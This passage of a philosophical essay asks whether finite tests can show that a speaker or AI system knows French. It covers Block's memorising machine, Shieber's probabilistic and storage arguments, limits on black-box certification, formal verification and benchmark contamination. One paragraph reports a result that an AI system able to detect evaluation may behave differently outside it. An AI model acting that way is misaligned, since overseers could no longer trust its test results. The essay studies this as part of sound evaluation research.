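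If the stranger really speaks this language, he will take *le phare ne marche pas* to mean that the lighthouse is working. A single question about lighthouses would expose him, but the examiner has no reason to ask about them rather than any of a million other things. The two languages might instead differ only in sentences of more than a billion words. No one will ever say or understand such a sentence, so the examiner's own French fits the deviant language as well as the stranger's does. By Dummett's argument, she can ignore this difference because it could never show in use.

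She can reduce the risk of the lighthouse case by finding out how the stranger learned French. If he grew up in Lille among people who talk about lighthouses in the usual way, he is unlikely to have picked up the exception. If she discovers that a candidate is running through an hour-long tree, she can predict that it will have no answers after the first hour, even though its record is perfect. In both cases the cause of the answers is evidence about answers the candidate has not yet given, and a defender of the behavioural view can welcome it.

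Block went further and held that the cause would still matter even if two speakers were exactly alike in everything they did and would do. Kripke's argument does little to support this claim, because the sceptic challenges inner causes too. Kripke considered and rejected the suggestion that a person means addition because she contains a mechanism that adds. A real mechanism is finite and can break down, so we need some other way to decide which of its outputs are correct.

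### Which causes are the right ones?

Those who hold that the cause counts in its own right have to say which causes are good enough. They can't demand that a speaker work as human beings do. Block imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology is quite unlike ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claimed only that at least one kind of processing, looking up stored replies, rules out intelligence.

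He said that his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, perhaps because it applies no general principles of learning or problem-solving, and admitted that he couldn't say much more. He didn't think he had to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive even if we had no better one. This is a fair way to refute a definition, but an examiner told to consider causes needs to know what to look for.

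Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition that a system must produce its sensible replies without the amount of searching growing explosively. Block answered that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his main point, because the condition concerns what goes on inside the system. He also thought that it might exclude human beings, whose own methods may only postpone the explosive growth, and that it would admit systems he distrusted. One example was a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Block believed that this computer wouldn't be intelligent, but he acknowledged that his case was incomplete. Others may well think that a system that tracks everything your brain does has rich enough internal processing to be intelligent.

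The hardest case for Block's view is a fluent human speaker with a strange brain. A notary in Lyon, for example, might have drafted leases and argued with clients in French for thirty years. If a scan showed that she processes grammar in a way no linguist had predicted, she would be like the Martians, and nobody should deny that she knows French. But the scan might instead reveal an immense table of stored replies. When asked what he would say if all humans turned out to work like his machine, Block replied that he wasn't sure. If "intelligence" refers to whatever humans have, he would have to admit that the machine is intelligent, but he compared the question to asking an atheist what he would say if he himself turned out to be God. This reply doesn't cover a single odd notary among normal speakers. It is very hard to believe that she has never understood a word of the leases, and anyone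 who says that she knows French but Block's machine doesn't has to explain what she has that the machine lacks.

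## The view that tests establish an ability up to a stated chance of error

Suppose a man called Pietro talks with you for an hour in perfect Italian, and a friend then tells you he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship for Italians. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, used this example to explain why people disagree about Turing's test. A boy can fake a cold because a cold is an infection that causes coughing, and he can cough without the infection, but Pietro can't fake an hour of fluent Italian because speaking like that is what fluency is. Shieber thought people who accept Turing's test see intelligence as being like fluency, while people who reject the test see intelligence as being like a cold.

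He agreed with Block that a machine that looks up stored replies is logically possible, so passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argued that passing comes extremely close to a guarantee if we accept a tiny chance of error and assume the machine must fit inside the universe. An examiner who takes this view gives up on conclusive evidence, but she can say how likely her test is to pass someone who lacks the ability.

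### Proof by questioning

Shieber took his model from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced into computer science in 1985. In an ordinary proof, one person writes out the steps and another checks them. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover partly random questions, and the answers convince her to a degree that she can calculate.

Shieber's example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by moving the points around, without adding or removing lines. It can be very hard to tell whether two graphs with thousands of points are isomorphic. Suppose a prover says he knows that two such graphs, A and B, are not isomorphic. The verifier can't work this out herself, but she can test him.

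1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B, and redraws the chosen graph with its points shuffled.
2. She shows him the new drawing and asks which graph it came from.
3. If he answers wrongly, she rejects his claim. If he answers correctly, she tosses the coin again and repeats the test.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover who can tell them apart will always be right. If they are isomorphic, the drawing could have come from either, so he can only guess and will be wrong half the time. His chance of guessing correctly in all *k* rounds is 1 in 2ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty. The verifier can't be certain, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by adding rounds.

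Shieber offered this as an analogy and did not think that a conversation was literally an interactive proof. One important difference is that every round gives a false claim about the graphs an even chance of failing, whereas a stranger with poor French might know the answer to nearly every question a particular examiner likes to ask. The examiner therefore needs some way of reasoning from the questions she asked to those she did not.

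### From a sample to the whole ability

Shieber proposed treating a family of tasks as a board, and the tasks a subject can manage as a red region on it. Test questions are then like darts thrown at the board at random. If 75% of them land in the red, the region probably covers about three quarters of the board, but four darts are much weaker evidence of this than a hundred. A candidate who can manage only half of all French questions will answer at least three out of four correctly almost a third of the time, so a test of four questions is too short to show that someone can manage three quarters of them.

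Even fluent speakers sometimes reply nonsensically, so Shieber did not require perfection. For illustration, he said that a subject has a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible inputs, including those nobody tries. He set the pass mark higher, at 75% of *k* inputs chosen at random. A false positive is a subject that would respond sensibly to under half of all inputs but scores over 75% on these *k*.

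We can calculate the chance of this by counting mistakes. A subject who can manage under half of all inputs should make more than *k*/2 mistakes on average. To score over 75%, he has to make fewer than *k*/4, which is less than half the expected number. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, limits how often anyone is this lucky. If mistakes on different questions are independent and we expect μ of them, the chance of making fewer than (1 − δ)μ is below e^(−μδ²/2), where e is about 2.718. A subject right at the threshold has the best chance of passing, so we can set μ = *k*/2 and δ = 1/2:

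chance of a false positive < e^(−(*k*/2) × (1/2)² / 2) = e^(−*k*/16)

| Random questions (*k*) | Upper limit on the chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 518 |
| 300 | 1 in 139 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

Shieber's figures for 100 and 1,000 questions agree with the formula, but for 300 he printed 1 in 10¹⁰, which is about seventy times too small. He added that, at this rate, we would expect no false positives even if we tested all of humanity. The formula alone would allow up to 58 expected false positives among eight billion people who lacked the ability. Shieber's conclusion is still right, because the Chernoff bound greatly overstates the risk. A subject who can handle exactly half of all inputs has about one chance in 11 million of scoring over 75 out of 100. For 300 questions, the chance of scoring over 75% is less than one in a billion billion.

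The same reasoning applies to false negatives. Someone who can handle 90% of all inputs correctly would score below 75 on a test of 100 random questions less than once in 10,000 attempts. But the test can't reliably classify people close to the pass mark. A candidate who can handle 75% of all inputs correctly is about as likely to pass as to fail, however many questions the examiner asks.

A standard of 50% is also very low for a language certificate. If the examiner requires a proportion *a* of all inputs and sets the pass mark at *b*, Shieber's general formula puts the chance of a false positive below e^(−*ck*), where *c* = (*b* − *a*)² / (2(1 − *a*)). With a standard of 80% and a pass mark of 90%, she needs 250 questions to keep that chance below 1 in 518, which took 100 questions before. With a standard of 98% and a pass mark of 99%, she needs 2,500. The number of questions grows without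 bound as the standard approaches 100%.

The limit of 1 in 518 applies to the chance that a weak candidate passes, not the chance that a candidate who has passed is weak. If 10,000 people take a 100-question test and only ten of them know French, up to 19 of the others could pass by luck, so most of the passes might be mistakes. Shieber confuses the two chances when he concludes from a good score that the subject's chance of lacking the capacity is exponentially small. With 300 questions, the false passes almost disappear, so his conclusion is safe in practice unless the ability is extraordinarily rare.

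A "random" question is harder to define. Shieber's calculation assumes that the examiner draws inputs independently and gives each the same chance. She can't give infinitely many sentences the same chance, and nearly all strings of 100 letters drawn this way would be gibberish. She has to decide which kinds of French matter and how often each should come up, perhaps by sampling telephone calls, letters and conversations in shops. Her error rate then applies to that mixture. A stranger who can manage 90% of it might manage far less of a mixture taken from law courts. In conversation she also bases her questions on earlier answers, so her draws aren't independent, but Shieber notes that this could make errors much rarer.

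Other philosophers had already defended Turing's test as evidence rather than proof. In 1976, James Moor argued that passing it gives good inductive evidence of thinking. Douglas Stalker replied that following a program was a better explanation of the machine's answers. Shieber saw no way to decide between these explanations without assuming the answer. Sampling avoids that argument because it supports only a prediction about how the subject would respond to other inputs. For the same reason, it can't expose Block's machine, which would respond sensibly to anything an interrogator typed in an hour.

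### A machine as large as the universe

Shieber responded to Block's machine by considering how much it would have to store. A candidate who knows in advance which fifty questions the examiner will ask needs to memorise only fifty answers. If the examiner chooses questions at random and the candidate still does well, he must have answers to a large share of the questions she could have asked. The amount he would have to memorise grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

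Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per character, once we allow for how predictable it is. There are therefore roughly 2ⁿ possible conversations of *n* characters, and a machine that has memorised them all needs at least that many bits of storage. Shieber then made a deliberately generous estimate of how much storage could exist.

- Quantum theory suggests that nothing could store information in a space much smaller than 10⁻³⁵ metres across. If every cube of that size held one bit, a cubic metre would hold 10¹⁰⁵ bits.
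- The universe is about 13.8 billion years old. Shieber allowed for 15 billion, which gives the part of it that could affect us a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres.
- That volume could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounded up to 10²⁰⁰.

A conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, takes less than a minute at an ordinary speaking rate. It can go in more than 10²⁰⁰ ways, so no machine in the universe could have memorised them all. Even if a machine could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more than estimated, a conversation of about 4,000 characters, which takes under five minutes to speak, could go in too many ways to memorise.

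Block had anticipated this kind of objection. He wrote that physics doesn't rule out infinitely divisible matter somewhere in the universe, in which case his machine's whole store might fit into something the size of a head. Shieber answered with the holographic principle, a result from the study of gravity that limits how much information a region can hold, based on its surface area, however finely its matter divides. This lowers Shieber's estimate of how much information the universe can hold to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

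A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014), also allows for the time signals take to travel, since a machine can't use a stored reply that is too far away to arrive when the interrogator expects an answer. If this delay is ignored, a machine that filled the universe could store enough replies for about 37 seconds of spoken conversation. Accounting for the delay lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, regardless of the universe's age or size. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would run out of replies in less than six seconds.

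The storage argument and the sampling argument depend on each other. A recording of one good conversation takes up very little space, so the size of the universe matters only if the examiner has reason to think that other conversations would have gone equally well. An examiner can also expose a stored tree in ways that Shieber's calculation doesn't use. For example, McDermott points out that judges could compare their conversations, because the same tree governs all of them.

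Shieber admitted he had not shown that passing Turing's test is sufficient for intelligence. He had answered one argument against that claim, and another might succeed. Block's supporters could turn to his imagined computer that works out what you would type by tracking every particle in your body. The storage argument doesn't rule out this computer, because describing one human body would take a tiny fraction of 10²⁰⁰ bits. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that he had gone too far in doubting the intelligence of a somewhat similar device, a robot that simulates a person's psychology. People who still think such machines only imitate intelligence won't be persuaded by a calculation about storage.

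The reasoning about samples matters more than the calculation when testing the stranger's French. Everyone agrees that he hasn't memorised 10²⁰⁰ conversations. He may have memorised fifty, but these will help him only if the examiner's questions are easy to predict.

### Why a transcript convinces only the questioner

Suppose the verifier in the graph test publishes a record of a thousand rounds in which the prover was always right. The record shouldn't convince anyone else, because she knew the correct answer each time and could have written it without him. People who watch the test can't be sure either, because she may not really have tossed a coin, or may have told him the results beforehand.

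Shieber argued that records of conversations have the same weakness. A judge could write both sides of a sensible conversation, or keep to topics she knows a program handles well. Researchers call the result a "cooked demo", and Shieber said that people in his field had learned to distrust published transcripts for this reason. He advised people to ask the questions themselves if they want to be sure.

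An anonymous reviewer objected that readers of scientific papers are in the same position, since they didn't do the experiments. Shieber replied that readers trust the publishing system, partly because other researchers repeat experiments and sometimes expose false results. An employer who accepts the stranger's certificate similarly relies on the examination board. The recorded answers are of little use to the employer without some assurance that the examiner chose the questions freely and kept them secret.

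Several tests at once can also give less evidence than one. Block described a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at the same time, with black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so they are playing each other and he needs no skill. Shieber wrote a six-line program that does the same in conversation by passing each judge's remarks to the other judge. If two examiners in separate rooms questioned the stranger by text message, he could pass both tests this way without knowing any French.

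### Average performance across a task family

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines more generally when a limited number of questions can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. In the paper, an item is a single question or prompt, and a task is a way of drawing items together with a rule for scoring the responses. Adding 17 and 25 is a task with one item, while translating a sentence from a French newspaper is a task with a great many. A capability is any summary of how a system responds across the family, such as its average score on each task or its worst score on any of them.

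This definition assumes the behavioural view, because under it two systems that respond alike have the same capabilities however they work. The theorems therefore concern only what an examiner can infer about the responses she hasn't seen. They also assume a "black-box" test, in which she can send items to the system and score its responses but can't look inside it.

The examiner can estimate the average score on a fixed mixture of questions by random sampling. By a standard inequality, 738 random questions are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points with at least 95% confidence. This holds whether she draws them from ten thousand questions or ten trillion. She does not have to assume anything about how the subject produces its answers, because the guarantee comes from her random choice of questions.

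She needs more questions if she wants a separate average for each of several settings, which Wu and colleagues call environments. Suppose an agency sends French speakers to hospitals, courts and kitchens. If these settings have no questions in common, a score in one may be no evidence about the others, so with *m* settings she needs roughly *m* times as many questions.

If the settings overlap, she can do better with one shared pool of questions. When a question comes up twice as often in hospitals as in the pool, she counts it double in the hospital score. Wu and colleagues proved that the number of questions she then needs is at most a constant times

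(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ) / ε²

where ε is the margin of error that she accepts, δ is the chance that some estimate falls outside that margin, and *V* measures how much the settings differ from the best shared pool. If all the settings are alike, *V* is zero. When they overlap heavily, *V* stays small and adding more settings costs little, because the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of *m*. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for some families of settings, no method can avoid this logarithmic growth.

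### Why no black-box test can certify near-perfection

An average isn't enough if the examiner wants to know that a system almost never fails. Wu and colleagues considered inputs made of *n* bits, of which there are 2ⁿ, and asked whether a test could count how many of them make the system fail. They proved that no test with *T* questions can reliably estimate this number to within *M* failures if

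*T* × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

"Reliably" here means that the examiner succeeds at least two thirds of the time on every system she might face. The result holds even if she draws the questions at random or chooses each one based on earlier answers.

To prove it, they imagined tossing a coin to decide which of two systems the examiner gets. One is perfect. The other fails on 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place, and is right everywhere else. Each question has only a small chance of landing in the faulty stretch, and the inequality ensures that the chance of any of the *T* questions landing there is at most one in four. So at least three quarters of the time, the examiner sees only correct answers whichever system she has, and must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of *M* failures or fewer is off by more than *M* for the faulty system, and a higher estimate is off by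 more than *M* for the perfect one. Since a coin toss decided which system she got, she fails at least half the time in these cases, so her overall chance of failure is at least 3/8, which is more than the one third allowed.

We can apply this to a program that adds two whole numbers, each below 1,048,576. Each number takes 20 bits, so an input has 40 bits and there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sums. Suppose the examiner will tolerate an error of 1,000 in her count of the failures. Then 2*M* + 1 is 2,001, and the inequality holds for any *T* up to 2³⁸ / 2,001, which is about 137 million. Even after 137 million questions, she can't reliably distinguish a perfect adding program from one that gets 2,001 sums wrong. If the two numbers had 30 bits each, 144 trillion questions would not be enough.

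The faulty program can be simple. It could add correctly except when the input lies between two particular values, which takes only a couple of extra comparisons. Wu and colleagues showed that an examiner can't work out everything about a small program, even by asking far more questions than the program has parts, because the exception could lie in any of an enormous number of places.

### How both results can be true

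The faulty adding program gets more than 99.9999998% of sums right, so the examiner who asked 738 random questions would be correct to report that its average score was close to 100%. Her margin of five percentage points allows about 55 billion failures among the 1.1 trillion sums, and the program has only 2,001. She would be wrong only if she also said that the program never fails.

Random sampling works well for estimating average accuracy because the subject can't know which questions the examiner will draw. A program that gets a tenth of all sums wrong will get about a tenth of a large random sample wrong. But random questions find common mistakes much more easily than rare ones. If a program gets one sum in a billion wrong, a test of a billion random sums still has more than a one-in-three chance of missing every mistake.

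The examiner can do better if she knows something about the system's structure. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which output whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. If the examiner knows that a program computes some parity function, and it computes the wrong one, each random string has a 50% chance of exposing the error. The program then has less than one chance in a million of getting twenty random strings right, the same chance that a prover with a false claim has of passing twenty rounds of the graph test.

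People who learn negation in a language seldom get it wrong only in sentences about one subject, such as lighthouses. An examiner can therefore reasonably take a student's correct answers on fifty varied sentences as good evidence that the student understands negation in general. She relies on what she knows about how other people learn languages, which the score itself doesn't show. She may not have similar knowledge about an unfamiliar kind of machine, so a perfect score from one may justify less confidence than the same score from a student.

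Sampling also requires that the subject behave the same way during the test as elsewhere. The stranger may speak carefully in the examiner's office but be incomprehensible in a bar, and no number of random questions in the office would reveal this. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved a related result in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* about whether AI systems follow the aims their developers intend. If a system can respond to signs that someone is evaluating it, good behaviour during evaluation does not rule out quite different behaviour elsewhere.

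### Proving software correct from its code

People who can read a program's code can establish what it does on every input. Suppose a program starts at the first entry in a list, moves forward one entry at a time and stops after the last. Anyone who reads these instructions can work out that the program never looks for an entry beyond the end, however long the list is. Running it on sample lists could never rule out an exception as firmly.

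Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to real software, with a computer checking each step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software for faults on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. While working on the proofs, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

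EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small programs for testing parts of the libraries. They establish that these programs finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Testers could try only a tiny fraction of them, and by Wu and colleagues' argument they couldn't rule out a rare crash from the programs' behaviour alone. The proofs avoid this limit because Claude worked from the code.

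Proofs also have limits. These proofs apply to a mathematical model of a computer running Linux on a RISC-V processor, so a real computer that departs from the model could still crash. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress that a checked proof establishes only that a model meets its specification, the exact statement of what the software should do. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right model and specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. For example, a program that never crashes may still give the wrong answer if nobody included the right answer in the specification.

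An examiner can't do the same for the stranger, because she has no code to read. Engineers who test a language model have all the numbers that determine its replies, but they would still need an exact specification of what counts as knowing French. "Does not crash" is easy to state precisely, but nobody has yet written down what makes a reply in French sensible.

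## Why the questions cannot be fixed in advance

Examiners can mark a French test without a general account of what makes a reply sensible, because whoever writes the test can list good answers to its particular questions. But a candidate who gets hold of those answers can memorise them and pass without knowing French. This is an argument against defining knowledge of French by any fixed test, meaning one whose questions the examiner chooses before the candidate starts answering.

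1. A fixed test has a finite number of questions, and each has at least one good answer, so somebody could write out a complete answer sheet.
2. A person who knows no French could learn the sheet by heart, recognising each question by its sound or by how it looks on the page.
3. That person would pass the test without knowing French.
4. Passing the test therefore can't be what knowing French consists in. The same goes for any other finite list, however long.

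The argument needs only the possibility of learning the answers without the language, so long lists are not a problem for step 2. In practice, nobody could memorise the answers to ten million questions, and a person who tried would probably notice patterns and learn some French. But she could then also answer questions that weren't on the list, so knowing French would still be different from passing that test. The argument doesn't need anything like Block's machine. It also doesn't count against the behavioural view, because someone who has learned only one answer sheet will be unable to answer the first new question.

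A pass on a fixed test can still be good evidence if the candidate had not seen the questions, but the examiner can't tell from the answers alone whether he had.

### The Scrabble champion who doesn't speak French

In July 2015, Nigel Richards, a New Zealander, won the French-language Scrabble world championship in Belgium. According to DW's *The French-language Scrabble champion doesn't speak French* (2015), he spent nine weeks memorising the official list of words allowed in French Scrabble, and thanked the audience through a translator after his win. In the final, he beat a French speaker from Gabon by two games to one, according to WESPA's *Nigel Wins Francophone World Championships* (2015).

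His friend Liz Fagerlund said, "He doesn't speak French at all, he just learnt the words" (quoted in WGBH, *Winner of French Scrabble Title Does Not Speak French*, 2015). She told GantNews (2015) that he could say *bonjour* and count to ten, so that he could give his opponents the score. He won the French title again in 2018 and the Spanish one in 2024, without speaking Spanish (Graham-McLay, *A New Zealander studied for a year to win the Spanish world Scrabble title*, 2024).

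*How Hard Is It to Conquer Scrabble in Another Language?* puts the French list at 386,000 words, so Richards would have had to learn about 6,000 a day. The championship was not a fixed test, because players draw their tiles at random. But a player only needs to know which strings of letters are on the list, not what they mean. An examiner who draws questions at random from a published bank has the same problem if a candidate can learn the whole bank.

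Richards does have an impressive ability that involves French, since he can tell which strings of letters are allowed. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which Kevin correctly sorts a set of Chinese vases into Ming originals and forgeries. If he has memorised the labels of those particular vases, his score shows only that he recognises them. But if he has memorised every Ming vase there is, Harding and Sharadin think it fair to say that he can detect forgeries. Someone can have an ability through memorising alone when the task family is small enough, like the multiplication table up to twelve times twelve. The argument against fixed lists applies to abilities like knowing French, whose task family has no end.

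### What an examiner can fix

The examiner can still decide a lot before the candidate arrives. She can adopt a syllabus, such as the Council of Europe's "can do" descriptions, which specify kinds of task without giving the questions. She can also fix a rule for choosing questions, such as opening that morning's *Le Monde* at a random page and asking the candidate to summarise an article. A candidate who knows this rule can prepare only by learning to read French newspapers, which is what she wants him to be able to do.

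Researchers have built tests for AI systems in this way. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a procedure that cuts articles into fragments, discards the poor ones and turns the rest into questions. Depending on the question, the system must put passages in order, fill a gap or predict what comes next. The researchers keep the procedure the same but make a new private set of questions for each release.

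A rule gives little protection if it produces only one kind of question. Suppose the examiner picks a French verb at random and asks for one of its forms in a random tense. This gives her tens of thousands of possible questions, but a candidate who has memorised the conjugation tables could answer them all without knowing what any of the verbs mean. Somebody has to judge whether the rule's questions cover the French that the certificate is about.

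### Would a secret list do?

The examiner could instead write one list and keep it secret, so that candidates can't memorise the answers. *LuxIT* (2025) tests language models on Luxembourgish with such a list, made up of 629 questions from the national language institute's examinations, which are not public. If the examiner draws her list at random from a suitable range of French, the error bounds in the previous section apply even though she has fixed every question in advance, because the candidate doesn't know what she will ask.

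A list of questions is hard to keep secret if the examiner reuses it, because candidates remember questions and talk to each other. Tests of AI systems have a similar problem. *M-GATE* (2026), a private test of grammar and translation, notes that testers have to send their questions to the companies that run the models, and not all of these companies promise to keep them out of training data. The exposure grows each time testers reuse the questions, but it matters less if they keep the answers to themselves.

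Even a secret list of questions leaves parts of French untested. Suppose one in twenty of the questions the examiner might ask is about telephone calls. A random set of fifty questions has about an 8% chance of including none of these. If she draws a new set for each candidate, someone who can't understand French on the telephone will usually meet at least one such question. If she uses a single secret list that happens to include none, the exam will miss this weakness in every candidate for as long as the list is in use. Other candidates will have gaps that nobody thought of, and fifty questions can't cover them all. A new set of questions can still miss a particular candidate's gap, but drawing one for each candidate prevents the exam from missing the same gap every time.

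Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which information about the answers can inflate an AI system's score, and argue that keeping the list of questions secret prevents only one of them. All five can also occur when the examiner tests the stranger. Secrecy stops him from seeing the questions, but he may have read the newspaper article from which she took a passage. She may ask him to predict the result of a football match from a preview when he already knows the score. He may have practised on so many similar tests that he can choose the right answers without following the text. He may also look up the answers during the test.

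### Carnap's reduction sentences

If no list of questions can define "knows French", we need another account of how tests are connected to its meaning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on this problem for words such as "soluble" and "fragile". He belonged to the Vienna Circle, which had held that a sentence is meaningful only if we could verify it. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), he argued that we can never completely verify any sentence about the world. For example, we can test "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" by looking at the sheet and, if we are still in doubt, doing chemical experiments on it, but the sentence implies infinitely many predictions about what we would observe next. We can only confirm it more and more, and at some point we decide to accept it. Carnap thought the evidence is often so overwhelming that we hardly have a choice.

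The claim that the stranger knows French also implies endless predictions about conversations he has not yet had, so by Carnap's reasoning, good answers can confirm the claim but never verify it.

Carnap then considered how to define "soluble in water". The obvious definition is that a thing is soluble if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. But suppose a wooden match burned up yesterday without ever having been in water. There was never an occasion when it was in water and failed to dissolve, so the definition makes it soluble, which is wrong. Carnap replaced the definition with what he called a *reduction sentence*:

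If *x* is put into water at time *t*, then *x* is soluble in water if and only if *x* dissolves at *t*.

This sentence makes a sugar lump that dissolves in tea soluble, but gives no verdict on the match. It gives "soluble" a meaning only for things that meet the test condition. Carnap also allowed pairs of sentences, with one test for having a property and another for lacking it. For French, such a pair might be:

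- If someone interprets between French and English speakers for a day, and does it well, she knows French.
- If someone asks her name in simple French while she is awake and paying attention, and she can't understand the question, she doesn't know French.

This pair leaves out everyone who has taken neither test, but we can add more sentences to cover more people. Carnap's example was electric current, which physicists can measure by the heat it produces in a wire, by how far it turns a magnetic needle or by how much silver it separates from a solution. General laws also let us judge untested cases. Other pieces of wood don't dissolve in water, and samples of the same substance are either all soluble or all insoluble, so the burnt match was not soluble. By similar reasoning, we can say that a woman who grew up in a French-speaking family in Lille knows French, even if nobody has tested her.

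Carnap argued that if we turned the tests we have so far into a definition, we would have to make an arbitrary decision about everyone who has not taken them. If "knows French" means "has taken the test and passed", no untested person knows French, even in Paris, and if it means "has not taken the test, or has passed it", every untested person does. Carnap thought that scientists want neither result and prefer to leave such cases open until they have more tests or laws. They can then add new reduction sentences without withdrawing the old ones, whereas they would have to replace a definition.

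This is a good reason not to define an ability by today's tests, but Carnap went too far when he said that a word has no meaning for cases that no test or law covers. If an untested man of unknown background walks past the examiner's office, it is more natural to say that she doesn't know whether he speaks French than to say that the question has no meaning yet.

New tests can also conflict with old ones. Suppose someone had proposed a reduction sentence by which anyone who wins a French Scrabble championship knows French. Richards would know French by this test but not by the test of asking simple questions. Carnap recognised that a set of reduction sentences can make a factual claim, here that nobody will ever get both verdicts. Richards shows that this claim is false, so we should drop the Scrabble test.

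### Benchmarks and memorised answers

AI developers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Many benchmarks are public, and developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which can include the benchmarks' questions and answers. A model may therefore have learned the answers even if nobody meant to teach it them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are trained to continue text. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a new question from one of twenty benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test question as leaked only if it appeared nowhere in the input and the model wrote it out in full with the official answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of the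 questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. It also copied the misspelling "examble" from one of the programming problems.

The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the average scores.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
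| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, and its score on HumanEval falls from 100% to under 4%. These lower scores don't measure its ability, because it might have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them. The new averages show how much of each score remains as evidence once we discount the leaked questions.

Fresh questions are more informative. The same researchers tested two newer models on 89 published programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that scores may be lower on new tasks because the tasks are unfamiliar, harder, or both.

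Checking whether all models lose about the same amount is one way to separate these explanations. In *Cultivar* (2026), researchers adapted sentences from FLORES, a published translation test, to different local settings. Most models' scores changed by less than two points on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference version. Two models lost more than eight points, so the new sentences can't simply have been harder for every model. The researchers found no direct evidence that these two had memorised the original text, but suggested the models might be overfitted to FLORES in some less direct way.

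*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer evidence of memorisation in a model that the researchers knew had trained on FLORES. The model often recalled a memorised translation even after they had reworded the sentence it was supposed to translate.

Not every published benchmark has this problem. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on the public and private halves of a reasoning test and found almost the same ranking on both (correlation about 0.97). Memorisation may also explain only part of a good score. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models scored on average 7.4 percentage points higher on multiple-choice medical questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. But the larger models' advantage over smaller ones came from questions less familiar to them, so greater memorisation of the test doesn't explain it.

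Sometimes a correct answer is a sign of memorisation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming task whose hidden checks required a parameter called `edit_only`, although the instructions didn't require it. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from what it had learned about the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

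### Abilities that resist any benchmark

Writing fresh questions doesn't help if nobody can say in advance what would count as a good answer. Harding and Sharadin argue that some capabilities are "benchmark-resistant", meaning that no suitable test for them is both specified beforehand and independent of the researcher. Their examples include making scientific or mathematical discoveries, writing beautiful poetry, designing new pathogens and organising a particular person's calendar.

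These capabilities are hard to benchmark for different reasons. Someone could write a benchmark for one person's calendar, but it would hardly be worth the effort. With pathogens, even training a model that might have the capability would be dangerous. Mathematical discovery seems easier to benchmark than Harding and Sharadin suggest. An examiner can set an unsolved problem and decide in advance to accept any proof that passes a computer check. No candidate can have memorised the solution, because none exists yet. But she can use each problem only once, and she would not learn whether the candidate can think of problems worth solving.

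Writing poetry is more like holding a conversation in French. A reader has to see a poem before she can say whether it is beautiful, and an examiner has to hear the stranger's joke before she can say whether it is funny. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that we could stretch the word "benchmark" to include tests in which a researcher contributes during the evaluation. In such a test, the examiner could ask the stranger to explain his joke, a question she couldn't have written before he told it.

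## How adaptive tests choose the next question

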